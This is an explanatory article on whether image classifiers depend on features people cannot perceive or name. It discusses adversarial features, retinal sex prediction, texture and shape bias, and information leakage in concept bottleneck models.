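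Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally made adversarial attacks more effective in small artificial networks. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples as well as normal ones, reduced superposition. For ResNet-18, they had only indirect evidence that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the representations of robust networks more accurately. They could not change the superposition in a real network to test whether its robustness also changed.

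If they are right, a pattern that looks like noise may slightly change many ordinary variables at once, including some that people could name. The experiment with wrong labels would still show that networks can learn from patterns people cannot perceive, but it would not show that every variable involved is impossible to describe. People may also perceive more than they realise. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes tests in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image, and did well above chance on most of them. However, choosing between labels is easier than recognising a feature unaided.

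### Sex from photographs of the retina

A photograph of the retina, the lining at the back of the eye, shows blood vessels, the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the fovea (the area of sharpest vision). *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict properties that people had not thought were present or measurable in such pictures.

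The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97, meaning they correctly rank a randomly chosen man and woman 97% of the time. They predicted age with an average error of 3.3 years, compared with 7.1 for always guessing the average age. Other predictions were much weaker. The AUC for smoking was 0.71, and the error for body mass index was only slightly smaller than from always guessing the average.

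Poplin and colleagues tested the networks on 12,026 people from the UK Biobank, most of them white, and 999 patients of an American screening service, most of them Hispanic and diabetic. The AUC for predicting sex was 0.97 in both groups, so the signal was not limited to one population or camera. But the training photographs came from the same two sources. In 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result.

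Later networks also predicted sex, though less accurately. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes a network by Korot and colleagues that was trained on 175,825 UK Biobank photographs and reached an AUC of 0.93. A network by Munk and colleagues reached 0.80.

Researchers have had more trouble finding the signal. Poplin and colleagues trained smaller networks to produce maps of the image regions they used, and eye doctors who did not know what was being predicted examined 100 of these maps. For sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc. Munk and colleagues also found information in the disc, while the fovea was important in Korot's network. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reported that, in people with diabetic eye disease, the maps highlighted the central retina in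 women but the disc and outer vessels in men. Such maps show which regions a network uses, but not whether it uses their shape, colour or something else.

Measuring known properties of the eye has produced more specific answers. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* combined measurements of the vessels, the disc and the colour around it in a simple statistical model, which predicted sex in young adults with an AUC of 0.78. Compared with men's retinas, women's reflected more green and blue, had more oval discs, and had one artery that ran closer to the fovea.

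Foveal thickness is another candidate. *Exploring the impact of age and gender on retinal and choroidal thickness* reports averages of 262 micrometres in men and 252 in women, with standard deviations of 18 to 19. The gap is about 0.55 standard deviations, so thickness alone would identify sex with about 61% accuracy if it followed a bell curve in each sex. By the earlier formula for weak cues, about 23 independent cues of this strength would together give an AUC of 0.97. These measurements do not show that any classifier uses thickness.

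People can measure and describe some of the differences between male and female retinas in photographs, so sex is at least partly a variable they had overlooked rather than one they cannot see. The known measurements do not fully account for the networks' accuracy. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still describes the specific features as elusive, even with heat maps. The rest of the signal might be imperceptible, or might consist of many small differences nobody has yet measured together.

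### Race from medical images

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy et al., 2021) reported that AI can recognise a patient's racial identity in medical images. We can provisionally class this signal as overlooked too, but whether that is right depends on where the signal comes from.

A network that predicts a patient's race from medical images might use differences in the body that radiologists could learn to see, or differences too faint for anyone to see. It might also recognise how a particular hospital takes its images, which would help if hospitals serve different populations. Testing the network on images from hospitals outside its training data would help to rule out this last explanation. Comparing patients of similar build and health would show whether race was a proxy for either.

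### Texture and shape

People can easily see and name texture, but they may have overlooked how much classifiers rely on it. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues claimed that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture, while people rely on shape.

To test whether networks rely on shape or texture, researchers used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. The set contained 1,280 pictures from 16 classes, according to *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026). A network's shape bias is the number of times it names the shape, divided by the number of times it names either the shape or the texture. If a network named the shape 200 times and the texture 600 times, its shape bias would be 25%, and its other 480 answers would not count. Networks tended to name the texture, while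 people tended to name the shape.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identifies several problems with this test. The borrowed textures included colours and pieces of outline. They also covered the background, so the texture class took up more of the picture. The people in the study answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

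Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape. A 6-by-6 grid also disrupted local shapes, such as the parts of an object. Smoothing reduced texture, and converting the picture to grey removed colour. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original pictures. CLIP is a vision transformer trained on pictures paired with text.

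| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape, and that modern training reduces this reliance. But their comparison between shape and texture is uneven, because by their own measures smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, and some modern training methods alter pictures in similar ways, which could give those networks an advantage.

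The two tests measure different things. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that pictures with conflicting shape and texture show which cue a network follows when the two disagree, not how much ordinary recognition depends on either. A network can also represent shape in its middle layers while texture determines its answer. Classifiers also differ in which cues they rely on. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on other kinds of images, those trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

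### When a predictive variable is a shortcut

A predictive variable is a shortcut if its connection with the label depends on how people collected the data and breaks in the data they later use the classifier on. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a network associating green backgrounds with frogs. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of frogs and other animals, with green backgrounds in 90% of the frog pictures and 10% of the others. The rule "green means frog" is then 90% accurate. In a new collection, also half frogs, where 20% of each group has a green background, the rule is only 50% accurate, even though the network detects green as well as before.

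Researchers can detect this problem by testing the network on pictures from another source, but not on pictures from the original collection, which have the same connection between background and label. The accuracy of Korot's retinal network fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on outside photographs, so part of what it had learned did not apply to them. We cannot tell from the drop alone whether the cameras, the people photographed or something else caused it.

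Whether people can see a variable has little to do with whether it is a shortcut. The chest drains described earlier are visible but don't help diagnose an untreated collapsed lung. The imperceptible features that Ilyas and colleagues studied worked on new pictures from the same collection, and may or may not work elsewhere. Their known weakness is that someone can deliberately reverse them. Nakkiran notes that this also creates a risk during training, because an attacker who invisibly alters the training pictures but leaves all the labels correct could make a CIFAR-10 classifier give a chosen wrong class 43.7% of the time.

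### Whether a missing name is permanent

People can sometimes learn a machine's variables even if they had no word for them. The program AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself, without human supervision. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method for extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero and showed positions illustrating them to four top grandmasters. All four got better at solving such positions.

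This is an encouraging sign that people may be able to learn variables they had overlooked or never named, although four exceptional players are a small sample. The players may also have improved their answers without learning the same variable as AlphaZero. Everything on a chessboard is visible, so the study does not address variables that people cannot perceive.

People can also learn to judge images from examples. *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods* cites research in radiology, dermatology and other fields where practice quickly improved people's judgments of medical images. People can learn to use the relevant features even when they can't easily describe them.

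*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words for machine concepts. A new word would help only if people could learn to apply it to new pictures and if it referred to something stable. That stability is not guaranteed when clusters change from one training run to the next and different dictionary methods divide the same representation differently.

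Coining a new word for a variable helps less when people cannot perceive it. We could name the scattered pixel pattern in the dog and cat example, but we would still need a program to measure it. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a network relies on such features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

One suggestion is to change what the network learns through adversarial training. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) proved for a simplified kind of data that a network mainly learns the non-robust features under ordinary training, while adversarial training strengthens the robust ones. Gorton and Lewis note that adversarial training also makes a network's units much easier to interpret, but takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy on normal pictures.

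## What happens when a classifier may use only named features

Designers can also keep unnameable variables out of a decision by giving the readout only the values of concepts that people listed beforehand. If such a classifier is about as accurate as an unrestricted one with the same network and training pictures, the readout may not need unnamed variables. This comparison is informative only if each value measures the concept it is named after, and researchers have found that the values often don't.

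### Recognising animals from 85 attributes

In *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) wanted a program to recognise animals that were not in its training pictures. They collected more than 30,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal and used an existing table of how strongly people associate each kind with 85 attributes, such as colours and shapes.

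Their more successful method trained a separate classifier for each attribute on pictures of some of the animals. Given a picture of an animal left out of training, the program predicted its attributes and chose the left-out animal whose row in the table fitted them best. According to Gao's course slides on the paper (2016), this method was 40.5% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. An ordinary classifier, which needs training pictures of every animal it has to recognise, reached 65.9%. The 25-point gap therefore reflects both the restriction to named attributes and the lack of training pictures of the animals being identified.

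### The concept bottleneck

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, made a fairer comparison by training on every class. Their classifier computes

ŷ = f(g(x))

where g turns the picture x into one number per concept, and f predicts the class from those numbers alone. To build it, they took an ordinary network, resized one layer to have as many units as there are concepts, and added a loss that pulls each unit towards its concept's label.

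They trained the two parts in three ways. The independent version trains g on the concept labels and f on the true concept values, so f receives g's predictions only at test time. The sequential version trains g first and then trains f on g's predictions. The joint version trains both at once, minimising the class loss plus λ times the concept losses. When λ is close to 0, the joint version is an ordinary network, and when λ is very large, it approaches the sequential version.

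One test used CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Another used knee X-rays, where the network had to use ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Version | Bird species correct | Typical error in arthritis grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 0.435 |
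| Sequential | 75.7% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 80.1% | 0.418 |
| No concept labels | 82.5% | 0.441 |

The network in the last row has the same narrow layer as the others, but its units can measure anything. Removing that layer raised its accuracy on birds only to 82.7%, so the other networks lose accuracy because of the concept labels, not the number of dimensions. The labels lowered accuracy on birds by 2 to 7 percentage points. They did not hurt performance on X-rays, where the sequential version matched the unrestricted network with about a quarter of the training data.

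Named concepts also gave some protection against shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird onto a new background, with one kind of place for each species in training and a different pairing in the test. The unrestricted network identified the species correctly in 37% of test images, and the bottleneck models in 50% to 52%. Species that share a concept had different backgrounds in training, so the background was less useful for predicting the concept.

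### What a score of 0.62 can carry

In the sequential and joint versions, f receives graded scores instead of yes-or-no answers. Suppose two species both have red wings, and g gives "has red wing" a score of 0.62 for one and 0.91 for the other. Both scores correctly round to 1, but f can still separate the species by using a threshold of 0.75. Researchers call this use of extra information in the scores leakage.

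*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the class, c the yes-or-no value, ĉ the graded score and H the remaining uncertainty. If the two species are equally common, knowing that the wing is red leaves 1 bit of uncertainty and knowing the score leaves none, so 1 bit leaks.

A single score can leak much more than that. Fifty red-winged species could each have their own value of s, from 0.50 to 0.99. If the readout gives the species with value sₖ a class score of 2sₖs − sₖ², the species whose value is closest to s always gets the highest class score, because this expression equals s² − (s − sₖ)² and s² is the same for every species. A linear readout could identify all fifty species from this one concept, while every value of s would still round to 1, the correct answer for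 red wings.

This can happen without anyone intending it, because in joint training the class loss changes the concept scores directly, and the update favours any difference that separates the classes. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a network that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" and uses it to predict whether a person is male. But some graded information is legitimate. A score of 0.62 might mean that the wing is dull red or half hidden, and a yes-or-no label lacks that information about redness.

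The length of the representation h is another possible source of leakage. If a concept score is the weighted sum w·h, doubling the length of h doubles every concept score without changing their signs. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, fixed the lengths of both w and h in one bottleneck. Concept accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. Fixing the lengths also confines the scores to a narrow range, which may have made training harder.

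### Making the scores binary

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested for leakage with artificial data whose concepts carried no information about the class. A bottleneck with graded concept scores still classified the data accurately. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 reduced accuracy to about 0.5, as expected with useless concepts.

Rounding has a less simple effect on bird photographs. Saralajew and colleagues trained a joint concept bottleneck on CUB with two kinds of labels. Class-level labels, which Koh and colleagues also used, give every picture of a species the same 112 values, decided by majority vote. If most pictures of crows show black wings, every crow picture is labeled as having black wings, even if the wings aren't visible. Per-picture labels record what one annotator saw in each photograph. After training, the researchers fitted linear probes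 to the concept scores.

| Source of the species prediction | Trained on class-level labels | Trained on per-picture labels |
|---|---|---|
| The bottleneck's own readout | 72.6% | 58.2% |
| Probe on graded scores | 69.0% | 57.2% |
| Probe on binary scores | 68.5% | 52.1% |

Rounding lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points with per-picture labels and by less than 1 with class-level labels. Information still leaked through the rounded predictions, which reveal more about the species than the annotations they are supposed to reproduce. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the annotators' own yes-or-no answers, the best one identified only 37.5% of the species.

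Part of the difference may be harmless, because each picture had only one annotator and a network that learns from thousands of pictures can average out some of the annotators' mistakes. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37% as the middle of a plausible range rather than a ceiling.

But binary values can also hide information. With class-level labels, a network that recognises a species by any means can output that species' 112 concept labels. It then scores perfectly on every concept, including those about wings, even if it never used the wings in the image, and f only has to map the labels back to the species. Eight binary values would be enough to identify the species, since they allow 256 combinations and there are only 200 species.

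The labels provide evidence that something like this happens. Class-level labels agree with the per-picture annotations about 82% of the time, so a network that reported only what the annotators saw would match the class-level labels at the same rate. The bottleneck matched them 95% of the time, so it must often have predicted attributes typical of the species that the annotator did not see in the picture.

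### Checking where the scores come from

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt (2021) examined which parts of a picture influence each concept. They concluded that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the picture. In some of their examples, a concept about the wing or leg depended on the whole bird.

Saralajew and colleagues tested this by limiting how much of the image each score could use. They trained networks only on class-level concept labels, then fitted a linear probe to the graded scores.

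| Area available to each score | Concepts correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| No small-patch limit (ResNet-50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| Patch of 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| Patch of 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| Patch of 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

From the first row to the second, accuracy on species falls by 29 points, while accuracy on concepts falls by only 5. Much of the species information in the scores therefore came from outside the small patch. Smaller patches also remove legitimate evidence, because a patch of 9 by 9 pixels cannot show the shape of a wing. The networks may differ in more than patch size, so the table does not give an exact measure of leakage.

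Even with small patches, the scores could rely on the wrong part of the bird. The patch that contributed most was near the correct part 80% of the time for concepts about the head, but only 18% for concepts about the body. Many body, wing and tail scores depended on the head, which is a good guide to the species. With per-picture labels, the figures were closer, at 59% for the head and 46% for the body.

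Another test is to correct the scores by hand. If a score measures the concept it is named after, replacing a mistaken value with the true one should improve the prediction. Koh and colleagues found that correcting two of the ten concepts in the X-ray bottlenecks reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint version with a small λ, which gave the concept labels little weight, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error, because the readout had learned to rely on scores that no longer matched their names.

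### Concepts written by a language model

Labelling every picture by hand is expensive, so later bottlenecks get their concepts from a language model. LaBo, introduced in *Language in a Bottle* (2022), prompts GPT-3 to describe each class and uses CLIP to score how well a picture matches each description. Its concepts for a badger include "black-and-white striped fur", but a photograph cannot show one of its concepts for a water buffalo, "heaviest living species of bovid".

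High accuracy does not prove that these descriptions matter. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced them with random strings of letters in one test and with words from an article on Roman law in another. Bottlenecks with a common linear design still exceeded 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes.

These bottlenecks compute the concept scores as W_c h and the class scores as W_f W_c h. Two layers of weighted sums reduce to one, so each class score is still a weighted sum of h. Naming the sums h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂ in the earlier toy network "jurisprudentes" and "fifth", two of the Roman law words, would not change its class scores. With enough concepts, W_c preserves everything in h that an ordinary readout uses.

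Tapli and colleagues prevented this collapse by adding a ReLU layer to the part that predicts the concepts. With that layer, replacing the concept words with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 from roughly 85% to about 60%, still far above the 1% expected from guessing. Readers can therefore learn little about a bottleneck's concepts from its accuracy unless researchers also report the accuracy with random words.

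The next table compares their bottlenecks with an unrestricted linear readout on the same network. The Perception Encoder is a recent vision network. The ImageNet100 figures use the best of four vision-language models for scoring the concepts.

| Collection and network | Unrestricted readout | Concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100, ResNet-50 | 91.3% | 90.1% |
| ImageNet100, DINOv2 | 92.7% | 92.2% |
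| ImageNet100, Perception Encoder | 96.6% | 96.1% |
| Places365 (scenes), ResNet-50 | 47.3% | 35.4% |

The gap is about 1 point or less on ImageNet100 but 12 points on Places365. It also depends on which model scores the concepts. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet100, switching from SigLIP, the best of the four, to SAIL widened the gap from 1.2 to 5.7 points. SAIL also supplied the scores for Places365 and for the test with random strings, so part of the 12-point gap may come from the scoring. Tapli and colleagues say their most accurate bottlenecks still need checking for leakage.

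On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, their bottleneck reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 84.0% for LaBo and 72.0% for another design that uses GPT-3's concepts. These systems use different networks, so the differences in accuracy do not measure how much a classifier loses by using only named features.

Some newer bottlenecks find their concepts first and name them later. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) does this with a sparse autoencoder. *AnyBottle* (2026) also uses a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and it matched or exceeded the accuracy of unrestricted networks on six datasets. On five of them, it needed 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear probe on the same dictionary. A small selection of learned directions can therefore be enough for classification, but people may still be unable to name those directions accurately, as the rabbit example from DINOv2 illustrated.

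### Adding an unnamed side channel

Bottlenecks with strictly binary concepts usually lose accuracy. Designers can recover it with a side channel, an extra set of numbers s that carries whatever the concepts leave out:

z = W_c ĉ + W_s s

*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that this improves accuracy but makes the classifier harder to interpret and correct. If s is wide enough to hold the whole last representation, training could set W_c to zero without reducing accuracy. The combined classifier's accuracy therefore cannot show how much the named concepts contribute.

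Concept embedding models have a side channel of this kind. They represent each concept with a score and a list of numbers, and the list can carry extra information to the class prediction. Saralajew and colleagues measured how much accuracy remained when a probe could use only the concept scores.

| Source of the species prediction | Trained on class-level labels | Trained on per-picture labels |
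|---|---|---|
| The model's own readout | 76.9% | 67.5% |
| Probe on graded scores | 69.7% | 52.2% |
| Probe on binary scores | 69.5% | 38.8% |

With per-picture labels, 15 percentage points of the model's accuracy depended on information missing from its graded scores, and 29 points depended on information missing from its binary scores. The remaining accuracy of 38.8% is close to the 37.5% achievable from the annotators' answers.

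The researchers also blurred the body part that each concept describes. In the embedding model trained on class-level labels, this lowered the concept's score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, about twice the drop from blurring a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19% of cases, and a person reading the scores would have seen almost no reason why.

Leakage measures can miss this problem. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated how much more information each predicted concept carries about the class than its true value does. The excess was 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and only 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM scores low because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts.

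A side channel or some leakage may still be worthwhile when the list of concepts is incomplete. Saralajew and colleagues cite *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) for the view that a classifier may then need some leakage to be both accurate and open to correction. They agree that designers need not remove all leakage, but think designers should identify where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting the concepts.

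### What an accuracy gap can show

Named features are enough when people already define the label in terms of them. The X-ray bottleneck lost no accuracy, probably because doctors grade arthritis by the same properties it predicts.

A network's scores for named features may not behave like the features themselves. *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) describes an experiment in which each label was a combination of simpler concepts. A classifier trained on the true values of those concepts was almost 100% accurate. Another was trained on CLIP's scores for the same concepts. When researchers gave it the true values instead, it did very badly, with accuracy near 0% in some cases. Part of the reason may be that CLIP's scores have a different range from the true values, which were 0 or 1.

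Even when the gap is large, the missing variables may have names. The original CUB collection has 312 attributes, and Koh and colleagues kept 112. With a longer list, more careful annotation or graded labels, a classifier might identify many more species than the 37.5% possible with the current answers.

A small gap shows that the readout can recover the class from numbers labeled with feature names. The network may still use unnamed variables, because g is an ordinary deep network. Its hidden layers can calculate the score for "has red wing" from head shape, an unnamed mixture of textures, or pixel patterns that people cannot see.
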